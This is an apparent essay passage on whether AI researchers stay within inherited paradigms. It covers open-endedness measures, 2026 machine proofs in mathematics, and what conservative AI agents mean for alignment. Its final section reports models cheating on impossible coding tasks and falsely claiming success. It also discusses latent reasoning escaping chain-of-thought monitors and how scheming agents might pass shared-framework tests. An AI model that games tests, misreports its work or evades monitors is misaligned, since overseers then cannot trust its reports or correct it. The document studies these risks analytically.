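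Faldor and colleagues reply that a system which produced only environments similar to its training data would still be useful. They also searched online for the environments their system had created and could not find them, though a new environment can consist entirely of familiar parts. More relevantly, they argue that a language model might go well beyond human data if its prompt includes a growing archive of discoveries. This is plausible because each new task changes the prompt used to generate the next one. But in the experiments on research ideas, including a few papers in the prompt mostly kept the ideas close to those papers. Faldor and colleagues leave the question to future work.

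Zhang and colleagues expect any such model to develop faults once a system optimises against it, so they propose correcting it regularly with human ratings. Regular correction could stop an agent from exploiting the model's mistakes, but neither it nor a reward learned from citations would correct a mistake that the raters share.

### Random exceptions, results and disagreement

The simplest fix is to ignore the filter some of the time. If the agent in the 100-task example spent 5% of its sessions on randomly chosen rejected tasks, each would average at least five sessions in 10,000 instead of one. The agent should still use learning progress to exclude hopeless tasks first, since random choice in Crafter would mostly select those. Testing rejected ideas at random also becomes inefficient when there are many bad ones. If a laboratory has rejected a million ideas and tests 50 of them at random,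 any particular idea has a one in 20,000 chance of being tested.

A filter could also learn from results. AutoDiscovery measures how strongly a language model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment, and rewards the change, called Bayesian surprise. In a simplified version, the surprise is the KL divergence between the two beliefs. An experiment that lowers the model's belief from 90% to 10% scores 2.5 bits, while one that raises it from 50% to 90% scores 0.5. Inherited assumptions then become useful, because refuting a belief the model took from the literature gives the largest reward. But a coding error can also produce a surprising result, and the system still has to choose to test an inherited belief when the model is already confident of the outcome.

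Amayuelas and colleagues would reserve the word "curiosity" for systems that predict how the world will respond, choose actions that should improve those predictions, and retain what they learn. Changing how a model samples its answers does not qualify, and neither would a bonus like CURIO's, because CURIO predicts changes in the language model's internal state rather than the result of an experiment. This matters for paradigm conservatism because only a response from outside the model can contradict what the model learned from papers. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) similarly argues that language models find new results when developers combine them with search and automated evaluators, though only for questions that a program can score.

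A filter that learns from results gets them only for tasks it accepted, so its wrong rejections may never be detected. Accepting some rejected tasks at random would supply the missing evidence, which is a reason to combine the two repairs.

The search could also use several filters and keep any task that at least one approves. But filters trained on similar text would probably share errors, as the judges that Hossain and colleagues tested did, so adding such a filter would rescue fewer tasks than adding an independent one. Adding a filter would also let more trivial tasks through.

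Disagreement between models could guide the search instead. Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention earlier work that sends an agent toward things about which a group of models make different predictions, because disagreement suggests there is something left to learn. In research, this method might have favoured neural networks in 2011 if at least one of the models had learned from supporters of neural networks. It would not favour an idea that every model rejects.

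### An observer who keeps learning

OMNI's filter judges whether a task is interesting but offers no test of whether a whole system is open-ended. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system's outputs and learns to predict them. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is novel if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later output T′ with

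E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where E is the average over chance. With a fixed amount of experience, the observer can always expect something harder to predict later on. The system is learnable if, whenever t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

so that more experience always makes a given output easier to predict. A system is open-ended for that observer if it is both.

| System | Novel? | Learnable? |
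|---|---|---|
| A TV showing the same kind of static | Not once the observer knows its statistics | Yes |
| A TV that switches to unrelated kinds of static | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo during training, as seen by human players | Yes | Yes |

By this definition, a design for an aircraft could be incomprehensible to a mouse, instructive to an engineering student and obvious to a far more intelligent alien. A huge range of tasks is not enough to make a system open-ended. Hughes and colleagues report that the novelty of AdA, an agent that trains in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, levels off after about a month.

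Hughes and colleagues prioritize human observers because they want discoveries that people can understand and use. A system can still go beyond current human taste under their definition, which requires people to be surprised and then to learn, as happened when physicists encountered relativity. OMNI's language model cannot learn this way, because its weights stay the same while the agent's list of skills grows.

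A human observer does impose two limits, because people can forget or fail to understand. In one of Hughes and colleagues' examples, someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles eventually forgets what a derivative is and can no longer follow the article on the chain rule. The articles are then no longer learnable for that reader, even if a machine with a better memory could continue. To a person, a sequence of discoveries beyond human understanding would look much like the TV that keeps changing channels. Hughes and colleagues still want human judgement to take priority, for safety.

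The other limit comes from the error measure ℓ, which determines what the observer finds interesting. The definition requires the observer to choose ℓ before seeing the system. An astronomer in 1900 who cared only about planetary positions would have seen general relativity mainly as a small correction to Mercury's orbit and missed its new account of gravity.

### Compression progress

Some researchers want to replace human taste with a measure of what the machine could learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber start from compression progress, which is the reduction in bits needed to store everything a system has observed. The total includes both the model and the data it can't explain. Suppose a table of planetary positions takes up a million bits. If a 5,000-bit theory of orbits leaves 200,000 bits of unexplained detail, the progress is 795,000 bits. Static yields no progress, and neither does a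 table the system has already learned.

An agent that has to choose a task needs to predict this progress before it does the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected future progress and ask whether past progress predicts it. Suppose the last improvement required a model of m bits, and the system has since considered models of up to t bits without finding another. Under two broad assumptions about which data the world contains, the probability of further progress is roughly

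2^(−(t − m))

apart from a correction that can be substantial. Ten more bits of failed search cut the chance about a thousandfold. The number and size of earlier improvements matter much less than how recent they are. Under a third assumption, which makes data that take long to compute improbable, almost no further progress is likely.

To test these predictions, Herrmann and Schmidhuber ran all programs up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, about 2.5 billion programs altogether. They looked for cases where a shorter but slower program produced the same output as a longer one. Recent progress did predict more progress, and further progress became less likely the longer a search went without any. This is good evidence about small programs, but they did not test the measure on research ideas or real scientific data.

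A measure without human taste can still favour the established approach. A search guided by it would abandon an idea after a long run of failures, even if the idea needed just one more difficult step. But the measure counts effort, not years, so a neglected approach would keep much of its promise. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also suspect that in richly structured subjects, such as biology, a long history of discoveries predicts more than their analysis suggests.

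### Which theorems do mathematicians single out?

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) compared computable measures with human choices about theorems in Mathlib, a large library for the proof-checking program Lean. Gangloff recorded which theorems contributors had marked as main results, which appeared on curated lists and which had names. A simple statistical model then learned to predict these choices from features such as the length of the statement and how many layers of earlier results the proof rests on.

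The table gives the chance that each method ranks a theorem people singled out above one they did not, when both are from the same area of mathematics. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Method | Main result | On a list | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Use in later proofs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| All features known once someone has proved it | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
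| Language model shown the statement | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Those features plus the language model | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

When the language model also saw the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them on curated lists. Gangloff attributes the model's lead on those lists to its knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach and survey. The features also predicted curators' later choices. Among theorems not yet on a list, they gave those that curators added within two and a half years a median rank around the 88th percentile, although the language model did better still. Both did much worse at predicting which of a paper's results later papers would cite, where the features scored 0.57 and the language model 0.59.

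The features involve no opinion, but their weights come from mathematicians' choices, so this method also learns human taste. Its advantage is that researchers can inspect what it learned. The weights favour theorems with long proofs that draw on several areas, and theorems that differ from earlier results. They also penalise theorems whose statements are assigned low probability by a general language model. If an explorer used these weights to choose its conjectures, it would inherit that preference for familiar wording.

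The method did much worse on definitions. Features known at the start scored 0.61, the language model scored 0.55, and later use scored 0.68. Unlike a theorem, which answers a question in existing terms, a definition can supply the terms for new questions, as a new paradigm must. The value of a new concept therefore seems hard for both kinds of filter to recognise in advance. Gangloff suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by their use.

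Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, would build a similar idea into the agent. They consider a discovery interesting if it lets the agent combine its basic operations in new ways. An agent with ten operations can form 1,000 sequences of three, and an eleventh operation raises that to 1,331. A useless operation would raise the count just as much, so the agent would still need to find out which combinations are useful. Momennejad and Raileanu propose ways to train and evaluate such agents, but they have not shown that their measure predicts which discoveries will matter.

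## Do the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that models can leave their inheritance?

During 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and at least one proof relied on a construction that a specialist had never seen. Several researchers had argued that language models cannot break with what they learned. They disagree about what the models lack and which systems lack it, so the same proof can weaken one argument without affecting another.

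### No step from experience to axioms

Einstein drew scientific discovery as a cycle in which a person jumps from experience to axioms, deduces consequences from them and compares those with experience. Zahavy, of Google DeepMind, explains the cycle with three kinds of inference. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, induction extracts a rule from many cases, and abduction invents a cause or rule that would explain something surprising. Zahavy says language models can perform deduction and induction but not abduction.

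Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because the data gave almost no reason to look for it. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall alike, as Newton's theory required. A program trained to reduce its prediction error would have found hardly any error to reduce apart from Mercury's orbit, and a hidden planet would have explained that more simply than curved space. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because it has to start from axioms. According to Zahavy, Einstein found the key premise by imagining how a falling person would feel, which a model that has only read about falling cannot do. To address this, Zahavy proposes letting models act in realistic simulated worlds.

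But Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's premises could plausibly derive the theory, and that a model might notice the conflict between Maxwell's constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time. Such a conflict is a reason to look for a new theory, and a program can search for contradictions. The hard part is then choosing which premise to give up. Zahavy offers no experiment showing that this choice requires physical experience, and the evidence that it did for Einstein is mostly his own recollection.

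### Nothing to test the new ideas

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a different argument in a speech in June 2026. He said that discovery needs variation, evaluation and selective retention, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. A model that imitates examples can vary its outputs, but if nothing tests them, a good new idea gets lost among the bad ones.

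Sutton's criticism applies only to models that learned from examples and do not evaluate their own outputs as they work. He gave the formal validity of a proof as one example of evaluation. He said that systems that add search, reinforcement learning or a program that checks results can already make true discoveries, and named AlphaProof in mathematics and Claude Code in programming.

### No part in the experts' conversation

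The sociologist Harry Collins made a third argument in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, published in September 2026, days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. He argues that intelligence lies in groups of people, not in individual brains, and that scientists at a frontier have to agree on what counts as data and develop a language for what they find. BACON, a program from the 1980s, supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it received data that already fitted them, whereas Kepler had to work out what to look for.

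Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, add that new knowledge begins in conversation among specialists, who write down only part of it. In an earlier study, Collins asked gravitational-wave physicists about a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists chose not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of its author or journal and the paper resembled other papers by cranks.

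This example does not fit well with the worry about paradigm conservatism. The physicists had learned in training what to ignore, so a model that missed their conversations might take the fringe paper more seriously than they did, which would make it less discerning but also less conservative. Collins and Thorne do describe one clear form of inheritance, which they call overshadowing. A standard answer can be so dominant in the literature that models repeat it even when a small change to the question has made it nonsense.

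Collins makes an exception for "closed spaces", where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, and counts mathematical problems among them. The exception also covers what Collins calls hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on assumptions and procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles.

| Argument | Systems it covers | What they lack | What it allows in mathematics |
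|---|---|---|---|
| Zahavy | Language models with no simulated world to act in | A way to form new premises | Proofs from given premises |
| Sutton | Models that learn from examples and do not test their outputs | Evaluation | Discoveries by systems that check proofs |
| Collins | Machines outside the community of experts | A part in making new language | Discoveries in a closed space |

None of the three predicted that machines would fail to prove theorems, so the existence of the proofs alone does not refute any of them. The content of the proofs matters more.

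### A code that nobody had used

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the release and the reaction of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years.

A unique game has variables that each take one of k values, and rules that link pairs of variables. Once you fix one variable in a pair, exactly one value of the other satisfies the rule. Suppose the values are 0, 1 and 2, with 2 + 1 wrapping round to 0, and the rules are

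x = y + 1, y = z + 1, x = z + 1

The first two rules imply that x = z + 2, so at most two of the three can hold. If all the rules in a game can hold together, finding a solution is easy, because you can try each value for one variable and follow the rules from there. The conjecture is about games that are only nearly solvable. For every ε above zero, however small, there is a k for which it is NP-hard to tell apart

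- games in which at least a share 1 − ε of the rules can hold, and
- games in which at most a share ε can.

The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is NP-hard. A fast way to do so would give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

Proofs in this area often encode each variable's value as a string of bits, then read a few bits to catch strings that are not proper encodings. The traditional "long code" uses 2ᵏ bits for k values, so ten values need 1,024 bits. A later "short code" uses fewer. According to Moshkovitz, OpenAI's proof uses neither and "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively. She still thought a more natural code might give a proof, so the model had not taken the route a specialist would have expected.

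The model inherited Khot's question, the definition of NP-hardness, the standard of proof and the general plan of combining a code with a test. Moshkovitz judged the code itself to be new. She did so on the first night, before anyone had properly understood the proof, and experts can miss an obscure source. But she knew the earlier attempts well, so her surprise is better evidence of a new idea than a distance between embeddings.

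Human researchers were also making progress. When rumours of the proof spread in September, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, discusses barrier results, which prove that a certain technique cannot settle a certain question. Such results could be used to test whether a proof is novel without relying on anyone's impression. The best-known example concerns whether P equals NP, meaning whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Theorists imagine giving all programs instant answers from an "oracle". P equals NP with some oracles and not with others, so any proof that settles the question must include at least one step that does not work with every oracle.

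A barrier result shows only that a particular technique cannot work, so a proof could get past it by combining other published ideas. Gasarch jokes that AI, unlike most mathematicians, is "merely combining known ideas". If a proof that combines known ideas did not count as new, most human proofs would not be new either.

### Results that went against expectation

A Fourier transform takes n measurements of a signal and calculates the strengths of n frequencies in it. The obvious method needs about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which dates from the 1960s, splits the measurements into two halves, transforms each and combines the results in about n more steps:

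T(n) = 2T(n/2) + n

The halving continues for log₂ n rounds of about n steps each, for a total of about n log₂ n steps. With a million measurements, that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

One of OpenAI's October papers beat n log n, a running time that many researchers believed nobody could improve on, and another did the same for multiplying whole numbers. Aaronson gives the new running time as roughly n(log n)^0.9999999999999. Even if log n were 1,000, that exponent would save less than one step in a trillion. The saving has no practical value, but it proves that n log n is not the limit.

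The Unitary Synthesis Problem is a clearer case of an overturned belief. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether, for every operation on a set of quantum bits, some oracle that answers in ordinary bits would let a quantum computer perform the operation efficiently. OpenAI proved that the answer is yes, though most researchers in the area expected no. A model that simply followed expert opinion would have tried to prove that the answer is no.

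These results count less against conservatism if the model was told what to look for. If someone asked it to find a faster algorithm, the doubt about the old limit came from that person. A system can also try to prove both a statement and its negation. If only 5% of 1,000 attempts go to the unpopular side, 50 attempts could still find a proof, and a checker will accept a correct proof whatever experts believed. Exact checking can therefore overcome a conservative prior, unless the prior is so strong that the system never makes the right attempt.

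An earlier result, from May 2026, disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. He had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using ideas from a distant field, as Quanta Magazine reports, and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Connecting separate literatures solved this problem, although it looked like a cliché when models did it repeatedly in research ideas they proposed from a few abstracts.

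Other proofs confirmed what experts already thought. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, notes that the proof rules out a class of quantum speed-ups that most researchers did not believe in.

| Result | Inherited | New | Earlier belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique games | Khot's question and the use of a code with a test | The code | Experts disagreed |
| Fourier transform | The problem and the way of counting steps | A faster algorithm | Overturned |
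| Unitary synthesis | A question from 2007 | A proof that the oracle exists | Overturned |
| Unit distances | Erdős's question | A counterexample that uses distant ideas | Overturned |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | A conjecture from 2009 | The proof | Confirmed |

### A new answer or a new question?

People had posed every question in that table. *Universities Need to be Bolder* (Robbins, 2026) objects that the mathematical problems "were already posed" and that language models do not ask about things for which there is no evidence yet. When Robbins asked Claude Fable 5.2 for something nobody was looking for, it suggested studying the fibres in old rag paper to learn about trade routes, but that was an old question. This is only one anecdote, but the proofs in the table do not show whether models can pose new questions.

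A new construction answers an existing question by existing standards. A new question changes what researchers try to find out, and a new framework changes the concepts or standards they use. For centuries, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate from his other axioms. In the nineteenth century, some asked what geometry would be like if the postulate were false, which led to the curved geometries that Einstein later used. A program rewarded only for proving the postulate would never have succeeded, because no such proof exists.

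Khot's conjecture also shows how valuable a question can be. Long before anyone proved it, researchers had worked out what it would imply for a wide range of optimisation problems. OpenAI's release included proofs of the main consequences without using the conjecture, but researchers had already identified those consequences as results to prove.

The choice of problems in 2026 was also conventional. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of the same famous conjecture from the 1970s, VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson recounts in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The conjecture says that no formula-like circuit of reasonable size can compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant. Anthropic's proof shows that the size must be at least exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, and OpenAI's bound has an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds exceed every polynomial,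 since nᵏ is only exp(k log n).

A list of successes also doesn't show how often models fail. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the ten solutions in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems "without success". One new construction proves that a model can produce one, but estimating how often models do so, or whether they fail more on problems that need new concepts, would require a record of the failures.

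A machine could also, in principle, invent concepts, although it is hard to tell when one has. Djajadikerta describes the Automated Mathematician, a program from the 1970s that combined simple ideas and kept the combinations that seemed interesting. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, but many of its concepts were already implicit in how its creator had written mathematics into the program.

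### Does a solved problem still signal a new idea?

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that language models can solve major open problems, but call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then simplify and teach. If a machine can solve such a problem without new insight, someone has to read the proof, as Moshkovitz did, to find out whether it contains any.

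Working on a problem can also lead to a discovery more useful than the answer. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but the attempt led him to a pattern in the differences between consecutive powers. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, which in turn differ by 2. For nth powers, taking differences n times always gives n!. Someone rewarded only for proving the theorem would have received nothing for finding this pattern.

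In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that the meaning of understanding has changed before. Nguyen cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to so many thousands of pages that no one can fully absorb it. Mathematicians also routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. This is a good defence of using machine proofs, but it does not show that the machines have produced new concepts. In the second response, Levent Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems and stop there.

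In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the more optimistic view that the advance in mathematics will carry over to AI research. A program can score much of AI research, so his view is plausible for making training faster or raising accuracy on a fixed test. It is less certain for deciding what to test, as METR found when it asked models to design evaluations.

### What is left of the three arguments

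The proofs refute the popular claim that language models can only repeat or rearrange what they have read, unless "rearrange" is defined broadly enough to include what most mathematicians do. They also limit Zahavy's argument more than the concession about proofs suggests. Zahavy treats proving theorems as deduction, but deduction mainly describes checking a proof. Someone must first think of the objects the proof uses, and one could not tell from Khot's conjecture that a strange recursive code would help. Proposing an object because it would make the theorem true is close to abduction.

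Zahavy adds that mathematics also needs the jump, but in an abstract landscape instead of the physical world. The new code is therefore evidence against the claim that language models cannot jump at all. It does not show that a model could find a new physical premise, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, or replace the axioms of a field.

The 2026 proofs don't refute Sutton's argument, since it implies that a system with a reliable way to test its ideas can make discoveries. But the argument has little bearing on research agents that run experiments or check proofs.

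Collins's argument still holds for sciences in which experts are still deciding what counts as a result. But Collins and Thorne also claim that the intelligence is in the humans who wrote the text. In 2023, ChatGPT failed a trivial variant of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing among three doors. Collins and Thorne say later models passed because people had written about the variant or corrected the models by hand. That cannot explain a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, because nobody had written one. The remaining dispute is about what happens after a proof is found. The new code will become part of mathematical language only if mathematicians learn to use it, and the Fields medallists also argue that ideas from AI need people to develop them.

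### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Exact checking protects strange ideas from reviewers' taste. Moshkovitz wrote that the paper on unique games seemed like the work of someone on psychedelics and was impossible to read without AI help. A referee might well have rejected it, but the program Lean could verify the proof whether or not it was natural, well written or similar to earlier work.

An exact check also makes a huge search practical. Suppose that one of 10,000 ideas works. A perfect checker approves only that one, but a judge that wrongly approves 1% of the bad ideas lets through about 100 of them. Someone then has to spend months on experiments to find the good one. If the judge is also biased against unfamiliar ideas, it may reject the good one.

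Most sciences have no such check on a new framework. Djajadikerta points out that Lorentz's version of the ether theory and Einstein's special relativity at first explained the known data about equally well, so researchers could not immediately choose between them by experiment. Evans reports that, in the survey of 6,749 scientists, language models did worst in fields with competing approaches and changing theories, where researchers have to interpret results in context.

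A model can score well even when its framework is wrong. In the 1840s, the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London fell with height above the Thames, and he blamed bad air that collected in low places. The low districts were also closer to the contaminated river. A model trained on Farr's records could have scored well by predicting which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest. But Farr had recorded nothing about microbes in the water, and no improvement in the predictions would have revealed that the cause was missing.

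## Would conservative AI researchers make AI safer or hold alignment research back?

A mistaken theory of how a very capable AI system will behave could be much harder to correct than Farr's theory of cholera, which doctors could revise after later outbreaks. Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as people intend, while capabilities research is work on making them able to do more. Language models now do some of both. If these models keep to the field's present methods, the systems they help build may stay easier to understand, but the models may also fail to supply ideas that alignment needs.

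### How familiar designs could protect people

Safety researchers hold several views that together make a case for conservatism, although they don't present them as one. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that AI developers will stay within the current paradigm, which it defines as learning and search, scaled up with more computing power and data and improved by better algorithms. If another paradigm replaced it, Google DeepMind would have to rethink much of the plan. Google DeepMind expects the current paradigm to last because it has most of the expertise and investment, and no alternative looks nearly as promising. A conservative AI researcher that kept proposing improvements to transformers would also make the assumption more likely to hold, though the plan doesn't mention this as a reason.

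The plan also assumes that capabilities won't jump far ahead without a matching increase in computing power or research effort. If so, developers could notice a new danger while it was still small. By extension, an agent that makes modest changes to known designs should cause fewer surprises than one that tries radically different ones.

Familiar designs may also keep a model's reasoning readable. Most current models write out a chain of thought, text in which they work through a problem before answering, and a person or another model can check it for signs of bad behaviour. Some newer designs instead reason in lists of numbers inside the network, which is called latent reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that such designs limit what people can see even if nobody trains the model to hide anything. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes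 partial substitutes, such as translating the numbers back into words. It also cites work by Ramjee in which a probe of a model's latent reasoning detected bad intentions even when the output looked fine. A research agent that never proposed latent reasoning would spare developers the need for these substitutes.

Safety evidence from one model may apply to the next if the two are similar. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan called bootstrapping, in which each generation of AI agents helps establish that the next is safe. The hope is that each generation can do the research the next one requires if the gap in capability stays small. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, doubt that the plan will work, but similar designs across generations should at least make it easier.

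Finally, people can follow research that uses concepts they know. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report that they understood and verified their agents' ideas much faster than they could have come up with those ideas themselves. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to be understandable. Conservatism might help keep agents understandable without extra training, though people can also more easily overlook familiar mistakes in arguments they already know.

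### Small steps to an unfamiliar system

Latent reasoning also shows a weakness in this argument. Its developers still train neural networks on large amounts of data and judge them by their scores, so they remain within the paradigm as Google DeepMind defines it. A conservative researcher preserves what its field values, but a benchmark that scores answers doesn't measure whether the reasoning is readable. A conventional agent could therefore still remove readable reasoning, the feature that safety researchers most want to keep.

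Readable reasoning can also become less useful without a change in the model's architecture. AISI found in pre-release tests that several properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, say that some are weakening faster than they expected. A model that needs less written working also gives a monitor less to read. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra can do without written working on mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed at most about six minutes.

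Many small changes can also add up. Suppose a tool for interpreting a model's internal activity loses 5% of its accuracy with each generation of models. No single loss looks alarming, but after 20 generations the tool has only 36% of its original accuracy (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Gradual change lets engineers adjust the tool each time, but only if they notice the loss and have time to respond.

Safety researchers may not have much time to study each advance. Google DeepMind's assumption about jumps concerns the amount of research, not the number of months it takes, and its plan allows for a rapid acceleration. If AI makes research ten times faster, ten years of small steps take one year. Researchers would see every step but have a tenth of the time to study each one.

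People can change the paradigm too. In the LessWrong discussion of an essay on automating alignment research, one commenter expects humans to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) directly, by inventing a new kind of learning algorithm. The commenter cites as a precedent AlphaZero, a superhuman game-playing program that people designed without help from AI. If people built superintelligence this way, the language models' conservatism would make little difference.

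### Why alignment may need new concepts

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people can check it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they use experiments or mathematics to judge whether an explanation is right. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, as in much of philosophy and in forecasting the distant future.

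Alignment research includes all three kinds of work. Reducing how often a model flatters people is number-go-up work, and finding out why it does so is normal science. Deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a much more capable successor would be safe is at least partly conceptual. Carlsmith worries most about automating the conceptual work, because people have often failed to agree on such questions.

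Carlsmith uses "normal science" more broadly than Kuhn did. Kuhn considered relativity a revolution, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check it with predictions and mathematics. A conservative agent could therefore fail even at the alignment work that Carlsmith considers relatively easy to automate. If the correct explanation of an experiment lies outside the field's current ideas, the agent might never propose it, even though people could check it.

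It is also unclear which paradigm an alignment agent would inherit. Carlsmith calls alignment a young field with few experts and few examples of good work, and notes that its researchers disagree about which work is good. Some think conceptual research is almost all that matters, while others consider it almost irrelevant. In Kuhn's terms, alignment looks more like a field that has not yet formed its first paradigm than one that needs to replace an old paradigm. A model trained on this literature might favour the school that has published the most.

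Carlsmith expects the full path to safe superintelligence to require new concepts and ways of framing the problem that people cannot immediately test. But Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that an earlier goal, AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts, won't require any major advance of this kind. Automated experimenters could first do a lot of ordinary work on checking AI output. For example, they could have two models debate a question with a known answer and measure whether the debate helps an uninformed judge find it. Better checking methods would then help people automate conceptual research.

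If Carlsmith is right, conservative agents could be very useful at first and only later hold alignment research back. The danger is that nobody will notice when this happens, because the agents will still be producing competent papers.

### Plausible work that misses something

Other critics expect AI to produce alignment research that looks good but is wrong. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski (2025) found that Claude 3.5 and o1 were fluent in established mathematics but unreliable when asked for something slightly creative. Their proofs often looked plausible but assumed the conclusion in one of the steps. By 2026, models' proofs had improved enough to make this observation out of date for mathematics. However, no program exists that can reject a bad plan to align a superintelligence the way a program can reject a bad proof.

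More recent models still sometimes put appearance ahead of correctness. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%.

Demski quotes a scenario by John Wentworth in which a lab asks an early AI system to work out how to align a superintelligence. The answer looks fine but is wrong, and nobody can safely test it by building one. The lab believes the answer and uses it in a more powerful system.

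One commenter objected that an AI system that produces sloppy safety ideas should also produce sloppy ideas for improving itself, so the dangerous successor would never appear. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether an improvement works in the short run and throw away the failures. The ideas that survive may still cause harm later, when the harm is much harder to trace. This reply is convincing for capabilities research with a clear score, where agents have done best.

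An agent could run every experiment correctly and still ask only conventional questions. This conservatism may be harder to detect than sloppy work, because a reviewer who looks for mistakes will find none.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gives an example from biology. Two studies tried to measure how long neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, take to be reabsorbed. One found about 1 millisecond and the other about 10. A researcher who trusts only measurements could repeat both studies, get the same two numbers and conclude that the answer depends on the method. The commenter argues that one study was not measuring reabsorption, though the researchers assumed it was.

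Carlsmith replied that people could probably test this explanation once an AI system had proposed it. The commenter answered that people still could not tell what the system had failed to propose. A reader can usually check a model's claim that a paper lacks a specific important concept, but has no comparable test for a claim that nothing is missing. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty when a benchmark meant to measure deception measures something else.

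Shared assumptions make such gaps more dangerous when people combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new agent is not scheming, meaning that it is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own, but that all depend on the same framework for understanding AI behaviour. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that

- the agent has a 50% chance of scheming before any tests,
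- each of ten tests passes every honest agent and half of the scheming ones, and
- there is a 20% chance that the framework behind the tests is wrong, in which case every agent passes all ten.

If the agent passes all ten tests, someone who takes the framework for granted will put the chance of scheming at

(½)¹⁰ / [1 + (½)¹⁰] ≈ 0.1%

Allowing for the framework to be wrong gives

[0.2 + 0.8 × (½)¹⁰] / [1 + 0.2 + 0.8 × (½)¹⁰] ≈ 17%

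More tests of the same kind cannot lower the probability that an agent is scheming below one in six. A single test that does not depend on the framework would lower it to about 9%, even if half of scheming agents passed. One paper that starts from a different assumption could therefore be more useful than a thousand conventional ones.

Human researchers inherit assumptions too, and Bowkis and colleagues cite belief in the ether as a mistake shared by a whole field. They expect AI agents' errors to be more correlated than people's, because copies of one model share weights and training data. They also expect some of the agents' mistakes to be unlike any that people make, so reviewers could face unfamiliar errors as well as inherited assumptions.

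### Who gains more from a conservative researcher?

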